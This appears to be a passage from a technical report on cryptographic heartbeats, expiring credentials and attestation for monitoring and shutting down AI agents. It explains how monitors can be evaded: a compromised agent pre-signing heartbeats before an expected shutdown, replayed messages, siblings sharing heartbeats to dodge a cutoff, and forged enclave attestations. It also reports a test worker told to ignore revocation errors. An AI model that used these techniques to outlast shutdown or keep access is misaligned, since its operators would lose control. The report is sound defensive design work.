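The method needs traffic in both directions, which is awkward for agents behind firewalls. The monitor can put the next nonce in its reply to each heartbeat, so that the agent still opens every connection itself. Each heartbeat then contains a nonce about ten seconds old.

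### Values broadcast to all

A monitor with ten thousand agents may not want to track a separate unanswered challenge for each one. *Epoch Markers*, an IETF draft (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, July 2026), describes a service called an Epoch Bell that distributes the same marker to the monitor and every agent. Each agent puts the latest marker in its messages, and the monitor accepts messages whose marker is recent enough, so agents don't need accurate clocks.

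In the example, the bell sent out a marker at 11:59:55 and the agent used it at 12:00:00. The monitor accepts that marker for 30 seconds, until 12:00:25, so two copies get through. Many messages may legitimately carry the same marker, so the monitor can't detect a duplicate from the marker alone, but it could if each message also carried a counter.

Markers reach different machines at different times, so the monitor has to allow for that skew. It also has to handle an attacker blocking new markers. If the agent stops receiving them, its heartbeats go stale and the monitor raises an alarm. But if the monitor is the one cut off and it keeps using the last marker it received, old recorded heartbeats stay valid indefinitely. The monitor should therefore fail closed, treating missing evidence as a failure. It can do this by timing each marker's age itself.

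### Heartbeats signed in advance

A counter and a timestamp together stop the attacks described so far, because the counter rejects copied heartbeats and the timestamp rejects stored ones that are too old. Neither stops someone who signs heartbeats before they are due.

Everything in beat 4,321 is predictable: the agent's name, its start-up identifier, the beat number, the time 12:00:10 and the status "healthy". Anyone who can use the key at midnight can therefore sign all 8,640 of the day's beats in advance, which take up about 3.5 megabytes at 400 bytes each. A small script on any machine can then send one every ten seconds. Each beat arrives once, in order and on time, so it passes both checks.

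A compromised agent that expects a shutdown could prepare a supply of pre-signed heartbeats. So could an intruder who gets an hour's access to a signing service without seeing the key, or a contractor whose pay depends on uptime.

Write $T_{sign}$ for the moment of signing and $T_{arrive}$ for the moment the message reaches the monitor. If the content was predictable, a valid signature shows only that $T_{sign} \le T_{arrive}$: someone used the key at some earlier time. Now suppose the message contains a value that nobody could have known before $T_{value}$. Then

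$$T_{value} \le T_{sign} \le T_{arrive}$$

and the message can't be older than $T_{arrive} - T_{value}$. If the monitor sends a nonce at 12:00:10.0 and the answer arrives at 12:00:10.2, someone signed it within those 0.2 seconds. A broadcast marker gives the same kind of guarantee, with a limit as long as the monitor's window.

The value has to come from outside the agent, because an agent that picks its own start-up identifiers can pick next week's today. The value also has to stay secret until it is due. The draft by Birkholz and colleagues has an option to send out a list of markers that receivers use one after another. An agent that holds the list can sign for every entry at once, so its signatures prove only that it signed after the list went out.

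### The Qubes canary

*Qubes Canary 048* (2026) applies the same principle on a much longer cycle. Every few months, the security team of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, publishes a signed statement called a canary. In it, the team states, among other things, that nobody has ever served it with a warrant to hand over its signing keys or plant a backdoor. If a canary doesn't appear on time, or omits an earlier statement without a plausible explanation, readers should suspect that someone has compromised or coerced the team.

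Most of a canary's text can be written years ahead, including the date, the fingerprint of the master key and the denial of any warrant. An intruder could therefore, in principle, make the team sign many future canaries at once. To rule this out, the canary of 9 September 2026 ends with fifteen headlines from that morning's *Der Spiegel*, *New York Times* and BBC feeds, and the hash of a recent Bitcoin block. Someone might have foreseen the story on the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks, but not the wording of all fifteen headlines. The block hash is even better evidence because Bitcoin miners find each block by trial and error, about every ten minutes, and nobody knows its hash beforehand.

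This gives only the earlier limit, since someone could copy September's headlines into a text they write in November. In *Timestamp canaries*, a post to the Qubes developers' mailing list, theinnovat... (2018) raised this problem and suggested recording each canary's hash in a blockchain, which would show that the text existed by a certain time. A heartbeat monitor already has the later limit because it records when each message arrives, but an auditor who later reads that log has to trust the monitor.

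The long cycle makes detection slow. The next canary is due in the first fourteen days of December, so if someone had taken control of the team on 10 September, readers might have waited 95 days for the first sign of it. The Qubes OS project also warns that force, blackmail or a compromised laptop could produce a false canary. Including the day's headlines doesn't prevent this, because a coerced signer can add them too.

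### How routers authenticate liveness

Network engineers faced these problems before AI agents existed. Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD) is a protocol in which two routers exchange short packets, often many times a second, to check that the path between them works. The standard *Bidirectional Forwarding Detection* (RFC 5880; Katz and Ward, 2010) defines a plain password and two stronger forms of authentication. Both stronger forms hash the packet with a shared secret key and include a 32-bit counter, but they differ in how often the counter rises.

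In keyed authentication, the sender raises the counter only occasionally, and the receiver accepts any number equal to or above the last one. Between increases, an attacker can replay the latest packet. Katz and Ward present this as a tradeoff between security and computation. It is a poor tradeoff for detecting crashes, because a crashed sender never raises its counter again, so the receiver can go on accepting its last packet for as long as the attacker keeps sending it.

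In meticulous keyed authentication, the sender raises the counter with every packet, and the receiver demands a strictly higher number. This defeats simple repetition.

Both forms also reject numbers too far ahead. The limit is three times the number of consecutive missed packets after which the receiver declares the session down. If that number is three, a meticulous receiver accepts only the next nine values, so one stray packet with a huge number can't make every later genuine packet look old.

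The receiver forgets the counter after receiving nothing for at least twice the normal timeout, so that a restarted router can rejoin. Katz and Ward acknowledge that an attacker could therefore replay recorded packets at the start of each session. Random session identifiers reduce this risk, but *Analysis of Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD) Security* (Bhatia, Zhang and Jethanandani, 2015) found that some deployments derive the identifiers from network addresses. The new session after a reboot then has the same identifiers as the old one, so packets recorded from the old session match it.

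Bhatia and colleagues also calculated that a router sending a packet every 3.3 milliseconds runs through all its counter values in less than 24 weeks, after which old numbers become valid again. An agent that sends a beat every ten seconds would take about 1,360 years to do the same. Replaying a recorded packet that reports "down" can also bring down a working session.

A heartbeat monitor should verify a message's signature before updating its records. Under RFC 5880, the 2010 BFD standard, the receiver stores the first counter value it sees before it verifies the hash. Ivanovskis (2022), in the mailing-list thread *Re: Regarding keyed MD5/SHA1 authentication for BFD*, called this a mistake. If a receiver follows the text literally, an attacker without the key can send one packet with an arbitrary number just after the receiver has discarded its stored counter value. The receiver then stores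 the attacker's number and rejects genuine packets as out of range. Katz, Ward and Retana (2026) have drafted a replacement for the standard, *Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD)*.

BFD also has an optional echo function, in which a router sends packets that its neighbour returns. An attacker can loop these packets back without knowing any key, so a returning echo does not prove that the neighbour is alive. Random content makes echoes harder to guess, but it does not prevent this attack, because the attacker returns the same packet that the router sent. A heartbeat reply therefore has to contain something that only the agent could add.

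### Cheaper checks for routine packets

Authenticating hundreds of packets a second takes a lot of computation for a small router, which discourages operators from turning authentication on. In *Optimizing Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD) Authentication*, an experimental IETF specification, Jethanandani, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose using a computationally intensive method for packets that change the state of a session and a lighter one for the far more numerous packets that only confirm the session is still up. At intervals, for example once a minute, a router requests a reply authenticated with the more intensive method and must close the session if none arrives in time. The specification keeps the order of checks that Ivanovskis criticised.

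*Meticulous Keyed ISAAC for Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD) Optimized Authentication*, by DeKok, Jethanandani and colleagues, describes a way to authenticate routine packets with little computation. Both routers feed a shared secret and random session values into a number generator called ISAAC, which gives them the same sequence of 32-bit numbers. Each routine packet carries the next number in the sequence. An outsider has one chance in about 4.3 billion of guessing it, and replaying a recorded number fails because the sequence has advanced.

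The number shows who sent the packet but does not protect its contents, so the lightweight format may be used only to confirm that the session is up. DeKok and colleagues acknowledge that cryptographers have analysed ISAAC very little, and in the specification they call it "completely unsuitable for use in any other IETF protocol".

An agent's operator has little reason to accept this trade-off. Signing a beat every ten seconds uses almost none of a modern processor's capacity, and the refund agent's beats contain a status and a progress counter that the lighter format would not protect from alteration. Anyone who holds the secret can also predict the sequence, so a router could give tomorrow's numbers to another machine.

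The refund agent could still borrow the periodic strong check, sending ordinary signed beats every ten seconds and answering a nonce once a minute. If the monitor raised an alarm after the first unanswered nonce, a store of pre-signed beats would hide a crash for little more than a minute.

### Two signed-heartbeat designs for AI agents

ATP's *AIP-07* (2026) is a draft for agents that record their identities on the Bitcoin blockchain. Each heartbeat contains the agent's identity, a sequence number, an optional message and a signature over all of it. A verifier must reject any heartbeat whose number isn't higher than the highest it has seen from that identity. *AIP-07* claims that this prevents replay, and that a heartbeat proves its sender is active at a point in time.

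The replay claim holds for a verifier that has seen every heartbeat and kept the highest number. A verifier that has just started, or that missed a few heartbeats, will accept an old one as new.

The claim about time does not hold, because the heartbeat has no time field and no unpredictable value. An agent can sign years of weekly heartbeats at once and leave a script to publish them. ATP recommends writing heartbeats to the blockchain where the proof is critical, for instance to demonstrate continuous operation over years. A blockchain entry shows that the heartbeat existed by a certain date, but the agent may not have used its key since the day it signed the whole batch.

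Agents that use this draft could easily fix the problem by including the hash of a recent Bitcoin block, as the Qubes team does. The sample heartbeats already contain a block hash, but it is the hash of the first Bitcoin block and only identifies the network.

One of the sequence rule's smaller faults is that the draft allows gaps of any size. A bug, or a thief with brief access to the key, could produce a single heartbeat with a very large sequence number that makes every later genuine heartbeat invalid. BFD prevents this by setting an upper limit on the gap.

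The other fault is in the sample code, which looks up the highest stored number and uses Python's "or -1" to fall back to −1 if it finds none. Python's "or" treats a stored 0 like a missing value, so the code still uses −1 after beat 0 arrives and keeps accepting beat 0 until beat 1 arrives. An attacker could replay beat 0 to make an agent that crashed right after its first heartbeat appear alive.

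AIdent's *How to Monitor AI Agent Heartbeats* describes a public registry to which agents send a signed request every 6 to 12 hours. The signature covers the time, the agent's identifier and a hash of the request body. It prevents anyone without the private key from writing a new heartbeat, but not from resending an old one. AIdent claims that only the key holder can send a valid heartbeat, but the guide gives no maximum age for timestamps. If the registry accepted any age, an attacker could keep a dead agent listed as alive indefinitely by resending one recorded request. With a five-minute limit, a recording would be of little use to an attacker. With or without a limit on age, the agent can sign requests with future timestamps in advance.

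The guide also lists "tamper detection" among its benefits, saying that a change in signatures may indicate a compromised key. But signatures change with every heartbeat because the timestamp changes, and anyone who has copied the key can produce valid signatures.

A more basic weakness comes from the setup instructions. The guide's first example has the host's scheduler run a separate script, heartbeat.py, every six hours. The script has the same defect as a separate heartbeat thread, and it will also keep sending valid, recent, correctly signed heartbeats even if the whole agent crashed three weeks ago.

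### What a valid signature leaves open

Even a perfect scheme can't distinguish a blocked heartbeat from a crash. Katz and Ward point out that BFD can't prevent two attacks by someone in complete control of a link. The attacker can drop the BFD packets and forward everything else, so that a working link appears dead, or forward only the BFD packets, so that a useless link appears to work.

The refund agent is vulnerable in the same way. Someone who controls its network can let the signed heartbeats through and block its calls to the payment service. Every heartbeat is then genuine and fresh, but no refunds go out.

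A second network route, such as a mobile connection, helps if the attacker controls only one of the two. If the agent sends a signed message before a planned shutdown, the monitor can recognise the silence that follows as harmless. Without that message, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent has crashed or an attacker is blocking its heartbeats. The operator can at least make the consequences the same in both cases, for instance by letting the agent's access to the payment service expire when heartbeats stop arriving.

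A signature also doesn't show whether the key holder is honest. Nonces don't change this, since a compromised agent or a key thief can answer each one within milliseconds. Keeping the key in a security chip makes it much harder to copy, but the chip will normally still sign for whatever software controls the host. And since a nonce shows only that the signature is recent, an agent can put yesterday's refund total in a message it signs today.

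## Permissions that lapse when heartbeats stop

Suppose the refund agent splits a batch among three sub-agents (agents launched by another agent). Each holds a credential for the payment service, here an access token that the service accepts for one hour from whoever presents it. At 14:00 the operator notices wrong refunds and kills the refund agent. The sub-agents keep running because they are separate processes, perhaps on other machines. A sub-agent that got its token at 13:55 can keep issuing refunds until 14:55.

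The operator can try to revoke the tokens, but the revocation has to reach every program that checks them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that pass an agent's calls to its tools. Two receivers each forwarded revocations to four gateways. When the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so delivery looked successful. Its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the test. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so that share doesn't show how often such faults happen. In a smaller test with a live AI agent, the same fault let through 344 calls over 20 runs, and these made 145 changes to files and databases.

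When a permission lapses by default, the agent keeps its access only while fresh heartbeats arrive. If the link breaks, the access ends even if no stop message can be delivered.

### Credentials tied to a parent's heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (HBHC), proposes that a sub-agent's credential should work only together with a recent heartbeat from its parent, the agent that launched it. The child shows this heartbeat to each service it calls. The protocol has four steps:

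1. **Keys.** The parent derives a key pair for each child from its own key. It also has a heartbeat key pair, and no child ever receives the private half. The child's credential contains a hash of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's identifier, which ties the child to that parent.
2. **Heartbeat.** The protocol divides time into numbered epochs, for example of ten seconds each. In every epoch the parent hashes its public heartbeat key together with the epoch number and signs the result. One heartbeat of 168 bytes serves all its children.
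3. **Proof.** The service sends the child a challenge. The child signs the challenge, the epoch number and the parent's signature with its own key, and returns this with its credential.
4. **Check.** The service rejects the proof if the heartbeat is too old. It then verifies the parent's signature, the hash in the credential and the child's signature.

The service needs only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key to check a child's permission, so it can reject an expired permission even when it is cut off from the rest of the network.

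Anyone who builds HBHC from the published algorithm should add two checks. The algorithm rejects old heartbeats but accepts future ones, because their age is negative and therefore below the limit. Deochake's tests did reject future heartbeats, so the tested code presumably includes a check that the published algorithm lacks. The omission matters because a parent can broadcast a shutdown heartbeat with the largest possible epoch number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the parent signs it like any other heartbeat, and the service's arithmetic allows negative numbers, a child could present it as a heartbeat that never expires.

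The algorithm also doesn't check who issued the credential. Both inputs to the hash are public, so an intruder with a copied heartbeat could forge a credential for its own key. Deochake suggests adding HBHC to signed access tokens, in which case the service's ordinary signature check would catch the forgery.

### How long a stopped agent keeps its access

Let $\Delta_h$ be the heartbeat interval, $W_{max}$ the oldest age the service accepts and $\epsilon$ the clock error between parent and service. If the operator stops the parent at time $t_r$, its last heartbeat has the epoch number $e_r = \lfloor t_r/\Delta_h \rfloor$. The service accepts that heartbeat for the rest of epoch $e_r$ and for $W_{max}/\Delta_h$ further epochs. Acceptance therefore ends at $(e_r + 1)\Delta_h + W_{max}$. Since epoch $e_r$ began no later than $t_r$, this is at most $W_{max} + \Delta_h$ after the stop. A service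 whose clock runs late by $\epsilon$ adds that much again:

$$W_z \le W_{max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon$$

With a 30-second freshness window, a 10-second interval and one second of clock error, the limit is 41 seconds. If the operator kills the refund agent at 14:00:07, its last heartbeat belongs to the epoch that began at 14:00:00. The helpers lose access at 14:00:40, or at 14:00:41 if the payment service's clock is a second slow.

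Deochake's headline 90-fold reduction compares the worst case for a one-hour token, 3,600 seconds, with the worst case for HBHC with accurate clocks, 40 seconds. If the stop comes at a random moment, the token has half an hour left on average and the heartbeat about 35 seconds, a roughly 51-fold reduction. Against a five-minute certificate, another alternative Deochake lists, the worst case improves only 7.5-fold. The comparison also assumes a service that accepts tokens without checking them with the issuer. A service that checks on every call can refuse a revoked token at once, provided it can reach the issuer.

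The bound depends on the service's clock. In Deochake's tests, the window grew to 70 seconds when the clock was 30 seconds slow and shrank to zero when it was 30 seconds fast, which also leaves honest agents almost no margin.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) avoids comparing two clocks. Each machine in a computing cluster sends heartbeats to renew a lease, a permission with a fixed duration. The machine measures that duration on its own clock, starting when it sends the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin so that it errs toward stopping early. This works for an uncompromised machine, but a compromised one can ignore its deadline. In HBHC, the service enforces the deadline.

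For machines without a reliable shared clock, Deochake proposes a counter. The service accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last by at most three. Deochake gives a limit of 30 seconds for this version when messages arrive in order. As with any counter used alone, a disobedient child can exceed the limit by using heartbeats more slowly than they arrive and saving the rest until the parent has stopped.

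### Tests with real agents

Deochake tested the protocol on a workstation and then with AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents worked in a sandbox on software tasks such as reviewing code and querying databases. Over five tasks, HBHC raised the total time from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds, or 0.71%. The overhead was small because authentication took about 6.5 milliseconds, while a model call took 1.3 to 8.9 seconds.

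In the main demonstration, five workers made continuous tool calls while Deochake killed the agent that coordinated them. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test ran, and they could have continued for most of an hour. With HBHC, set to a 20-second limit, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so HBHC shortened the period of access without slowing the workers during it. A chart in the paper shows 175 calls for tokens and zero for HBHC, but the zero leaves out those 48 calls.

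In another test, a worker was told to ignore authentication errors and keep going. With only guardrails in place, it made 20 calls after the revocation. With HBHC, it kept trying, but the service refused all ten attempts.

The largest live test used 49 agents in four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. In a deep tree, the service has to verify signatures for every level above the caller. Otherwise, a coordinator that outlived the root could let its own workers keep their access.

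These tests support the timing claim under controlled conditions. Deochake simulated long-distance links between containers rather than running HBHC across data centres in several regions, and did not distribute heartbeats to more than 10,000 endpoints. The live tests used a single model. Nobody has yet checked the pen-and-paper proofs with automated tools for security protocols.

### What the bound leaves out

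HBHC does not detect misbehaviour. Deochake gives the total exposure as the time until the operator decides to stop the agent plus the time until access lapses. If the operator takes 20 minutes to notice the wrong refunds, the 40 seconds until access lapses add little to the total. Until the operator intervenes, the parent's heartbeats keep access active even if the child or the parent itself is misbehaving.

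A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can sign a new heartbeat in every epoch. The operator then has to replace the public key stored at each service, and a service that is offline keeps accepting heartbeats signed with the stolen key. The bound therefore assumes that parents keep their keys in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor.

Pre-signed heartbeats weaken the bound even without any theft. Only the epoch number changes from one heartbeat to the next, and anyone can predict it. At the signing speed Deochake measured, a compromised parent that expects a shutdown could sign a year of heartbeats, one for every ten seconds, in under three minutes and hand them to its children.

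HBHC even offers this as a feature. A parent can prepare heartbeats for a planned disconnection, or as a buffer against lost messages. Deochake considers this safe when the operator controls the shutdown, because the prepared heartbeats expire within the period they cover, $T_{pre}$. But the service also accepts the last of them for the usual freshness window, so the limit becomes

$$W_z \le T_{pre} + W_{max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon$$

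With an hour of prepared heartbeats and accurate clocks, that is 3,640 seconds, slightly worse than the one-hour token. Deochake recommends limiting the supply to a small multiple of the freshness window, and notes that the operator can cancel unused heartbeats early by changing the heartbeat key. This requires contact with the services, so the protection no longer works offline. Adding an unpredictable broadcast value to each heartbeat would prevent pre-signing, but the services would need to receive that value too.

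Cutting off a single child is also less reliable than Deochake suggests. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that child and waits for the last one it received to expire. But all siblings receive the same heartbeat, so any one of them can get around the cutoff by passing a copy to the excluded child.

The bound does not cover work that a service has already accepted. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a task that leaves a message in a queue before the operator cancels the task, revokes its token and watches its process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the message and act on it. They consider heartbeat-renewed credentials one useful measure among several, and add a fence, a rule at the receiving service that rejects anything originating from the cancelled authority. In their small test suite, a late action was accepted when the task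 was only cancelled, but rejected when a fence was in place. For the refund agent, the payment provider would have to check the parent's status again just before moving the money.

### Microsoft's liveness gate

A design proposal of 12 April 2026, Microsoft's *ADR 0005* (2026), uses heartbeats to control the authority of the agent that sends them. It deals with what Microsoft calls ghost agents: an agent passes a check, crashes, and still has a high trust score an hour later, so others keep sending it work. Lowering the score for missed heartbeats might not be enough if the score was high to begin with. The proposal therefore requires three separate conditions, all of which must hold:

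$$\text{may act} = \text{identity valid} \wedge \text{authority valid} \wedge \text{liveness active}$$

By default an agent's liveness lasts 300 seconds, and the agent renews it every 150. If no heartbeat arrives for 300 seconds, the system suspends the agent's authority, and the next heartbeat restores it immediately. After 600 seconds the liveness record expires. A returning agent must then show that its delegation, the grant of authority from its principal, is still valid. The agent needs a new delegation only if the old one has expired or been revoked.

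Suspension before expiry suits agents that restart often, since nobody has to reapprove them after a short outage. With the default timing, though, if one heartbeat is lost, the next is due just as the 300 seconds run out, so a slight delay suspends a healthy agent.

The heartbeat contains the agent's identity, a timestamp and a hash of its chain of delegations. Only the timestamp indicates that a heartbeat is fresh, so an agent can prepare heartbeats in advance. Microsoft does not describe a signature on the heartbeat or a rule for rejecting future timestamps, and an implementation would need both.

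This gate would not have stopped the refund helpers. They were running and could send their own heartbeats, so all three conditions would have held until their delegation ended. HBHC would have stopped them because it checks whether the parent is alive. To cover both cases, an operator could require a recent heartbeat from the agent and from every agent above it.

### A watchdog that needs signed permission

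A program that loses a credential can keep running. A helper without access to the payment service can still read local files, use the processor and call any service that doesn't check heartbeats. An operator can regain control of the whole machine by reversing the direction of the messages, so that the machine must keep receiving permission to run.

Xu, Huber and colleagues built such a system, CIDER, for small connected devices such as traffic sensors and elevator controllers (*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, 2019). CIDER's authenticated watchdog accepts only a ticket signed by a remote server, the hub, whereas an ordinary watchdog accepts a reset command from any software on the device, including an intruder's.

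When the device starts, trusted code gives the watchdog the hub's public key and a time limit, such as one day. Nothing on the device can switch the watchdog off after that. The device's main software must fetch a nonce from the watchdog and send it to the hub with signed evidence of which software is running. If the hub accepts the evidence, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and the number of seconds to add. The watchdog checks the signature and the nonce before it extends the countdown. Because the nonce comes from the watchdog, neither an old ticket nor one signed in advance will work.

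If no valid ticket arrives in time, the watchdog resets the device. The trusted code runs first after every reset and starts only software the hub has approved, downloading a replacement if necessary. An intruder who fully controls the main software can refuse to cooperate only until the countdown ends.

Xu and colleagues built the watchdog on a separate board whose processor cost less than $3 in volume. Fetching a ticket every minute slowed three test devices by 0.28% to 0.64%. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a follow-up system that needs no extra board because it runs the watchdog in a protected part of the device's own processor.

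An operator could protect an AI agent's host in this way, but the checks CIDER's hub makes would miss an agent misled by planted instructions. The hub checks the device's identity and a hash of its software. Planted instructions don't change that hash, so the hub would keep issuing tickets. The operator would need to make tickets also depend on outside evidence, such as the payment provider's records.

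### The cost of failing closed

All these designs fail closed, so anyone who can block heartbeats or tickets can stop honest agents. If a service gives honest agents extra time during an outage, agents whose parent the operator has stopped get that time too.

The table shows this for HBHC with 10-second heartbeats and accurate clocks. With a grace period, the service accepts older heartbeats than usual. In the rows with prepared heartbeats, the supply is assumed to be full when the trouble starts.

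| Setting | Blockage an honest agent is sure to survive | Longest access after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s freshness window | 30 s | 40 s |
| With a grace period of 3 heartbeats | 60 s | 70 s |
| With 10 minutes of prepared heartbeats | 10 min 30 s | 10 min 40 s |
| With 1 hour of prepared heartbeats | 1 h 30 s | 1 h 40 s |

Deochake describes the grace period and the prepared heartbeats as ways to reduce false denials without weakening safety, but both lengthen the times in the second column. Sending each heartbeat over two independent routes is better because it protects honest agents from ordinary message loss without changing the limit.

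In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats caused services to refuse only 0.15% of legitimate attempts. But the simulation dropped each heartbeat independently, which understates the refusals that bursts of loss would cause. On the link between Switzerland and Japan, the five longest bursts each lasted more than 50 seconds, long enough to lock out honest agents under the settings in the first row of the table.

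Such lockouts are larger in a hierarchy because one blocked or crashed root stops every agent below it, which in Deochake's largest live test meant 48 agents. It can also stop agents that have a second legitimate source of work. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking delegated authority, requires that an agent stay active if another valid chain of authority supports it. An HBHC credential names a single parent, so a helper that two agents share would need a credential from each.

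CIDER's designers assumed that an attacker can't block the network forever, and cited a finding that fewer than 1% of network-flooding attacks in one quarter of 2015 lasted more than a day. For longer outages they suggested a safe mode, in which an elevator controller, for example, could keep the elevator running with its network connection switched off. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that attackers could easily make devices unavailable by interfering with the tickets. Its redesign checks whether a network fault or an attack caused the disruption, and keeps the device usable in a minimal mode in the meantime. Under network attack, availability rose from 1.66% with Lazarus to 99.95% with the redesign, although the second figure counts time in the minimal mode as uptime.

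An AI agent can have a minimal mode too if its services set different limits on heartbeat age for different actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do to computer infrastructure, blocks high-consequence actions when it can't obtain fresh revocation data. The payment service could likewise require a heartbeat at most 30 seconds old before it sends money, while the order database accepts one up to an hour old. During a ten-minute outage, the refund helpers could still look up orders and prepare refunds, but payments would wait until heartbeats returned.

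## Protecting the sender with hardware, attestation and chained records

Signed heartbeats are only as safe as the key that signs them, and so are credentials that lapse when a parent's heartbeat stops. An intruder who copies the key can keep signing after the operator shuts the agent down, but one who can only use it in place can no longer sign once the operator switches off the host.

### Where to keep the signing key

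The simplest place to keep the key is a file or variable that the agent's own process reads. This is enough to protect it from people on the network. But an AI agent that can run commands can read anything its user account can read, so instructions planted in a customer's email might get the agent to disclose the key.

The signing key can be kept in a separate process that runs under its own user account. The agent sends this process a message and gets back a signature, but the operating system stops the agent from reading the key. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the operator can run the signing process on the host, so that even an intruder who controls the whole virtual machine can't copy the key.

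A security chip can create the key internally and never release it. An enclave can also hold a key, and it can run part of the agent's program in memory that the host's administrator can't read.

| Place of the key | Who can copy it | Who can get false messages signed without copying it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent, an intruder in its account, the host's administrator | No one else |
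| A separate process | The host's administrator | The agent and intruders in its account |
| The host, outside the agent's virtual machine | Whoever controls the host | Anyone who controls the virtual machine |
| A security chip | Someone who can attack the chip physically | Anyone who controls the host's software |
| An enclave | Someone who can attack the machine physically | Anyone who controls what goes into the enclave |

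The table is accurate only if each barrier works. An intruder who controls the agent's account can exploit a flaw in the operating system to take control of the host, and the second row then no longer holds.

A signer can also limit pre-signing by adding the time and the counter itself and signing only one heartbeat every ten seconds, so that a compromised agent can't collect signed heartbeats in advance. This requires a clock that neither the agent nor the host can change. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, note that many enclaves have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside. The monitor has to send those enclaves a nonce.

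Wherever the signer is placed, the agent can still give it a false status. If a third of the refunds fail and the agent reports "all sent", the signer will sign that. To prevent this, the signer has to gather the facts itself, for example by counting the payment service's replies as they pass through. A security chip can't do this alone. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the common type of security chip, collects nothing and depends on another component to supply its values. What the TPM signs is therefore only as reliable as that component.

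### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a monitor find out which software is sending data to the chip. RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, names the parts of this process. The attester is the machine being examined, and it produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to grant access.

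In the refund example, the agent's host is the attester, the operator's security team runs the verifier, and the payment service is the relying party. One exchange could go like this:

1. **Start-up.** Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel hashes the refund agent's program. The chip stores each hash so that software loaded later can't change it.
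2. **Challenge.** At 14:00:00.0 the verifier sends the host a nonce.
3. **Evidence.** The chip signs the nonce together with the stored hashes, and the host returns them.
4. **Appraisal.** At 14:00:00.4 the verifier checks the nonce and the signature. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier then compares the hashes with reference values, here the known hashes of version 4.2 of the agent and of the approved system software.
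5. **Result.** The verifier signs a statement that the host passed, valid for five minutes.
6. **Decision.** The host shows this result to the payment service, which checks it against its own policy and accepts refunds until the result expires.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the passport model, because the host carries the result from one party to another. In the background-check model, the host gives its evidence to the payment service, which forwards it to the verifier. In both models, the relying party starts by assuming that the host does not comply. If the verifier is unreachable, no new result arrives and the payment service refuses, so attestation fails closed.

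Each layer hashes the next one before running it, so if one layer is compromised, the hashes of the layers above it can't be trusted. If someone replaces the kernel with one that always reports the hash of agent version 4.2, the reported hash no longer shows which version is running. The verifier can still detect the replacement, because the bootloader hashed the altered kernel before it ran.

A successful exchange proves that a genuine chip signed these hashes after 14:00:00.0, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the hashes may be much older. If the host started on Monday and an intruder exploited a flaw in the running agent on Wednesday, Thursday's evidence may still contain Monday's hashes, and they will match. Repeating the measurement while the program runs narrows this gap, although the state can change again a moment later.

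Attestation provides even less evidence about what a language model decided after it loaded. As with CIDER's tickets, a planted instruction that diverts the money leaves the hash of version 4.2 unchanged. Many agents also call a model on another company's servers, so the host's evidence covers the program that makes the call but not the model. An operator could rule out a swapped model by also attesting the model's machine and including the model's file in the hashes, but the text the model reads would still vary from one refund to the next.

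For liveness, attestation is most useful when it covers the heartbeat key. The evidence can include the public half of a key that only the approved software can use, so the monitor can verify that heartbeats signed with that key come from the attested machine. Without that link, an intruder could use an uncompromised machine to pass attestation and send heartbeats from another.

### The 2025 attacks on enclaves

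All of this depends on the attestation key, which signs the evidence, staying secret. In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that undermine that secrecy: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for enclaves and for virtual machines with similar protection. In each attack, someone with physical access to the server puts a small device on the connection between processor and memory.

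The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), worked on the newest hardware. The researchers built their device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at around $170,000. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign evidence for software running without protection. They also passed off an attestation of an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own. They extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's processors.

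Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel in addition to having physical access to the hardware. The machine's owner can easily meet both conditions.

Intel and AMD replied on 28 October 2025. In the security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel restated its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigations for the same reason. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel had advised relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will probably last as long as the hardware.

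The vendors' position is defensible for a server in a guarded data centre, where they expect these processors to run, but a valid attestation doesn't show where the processor is. Google publishes the start-up software for one type of protected virtual machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on enclaves, anyone could run this software in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

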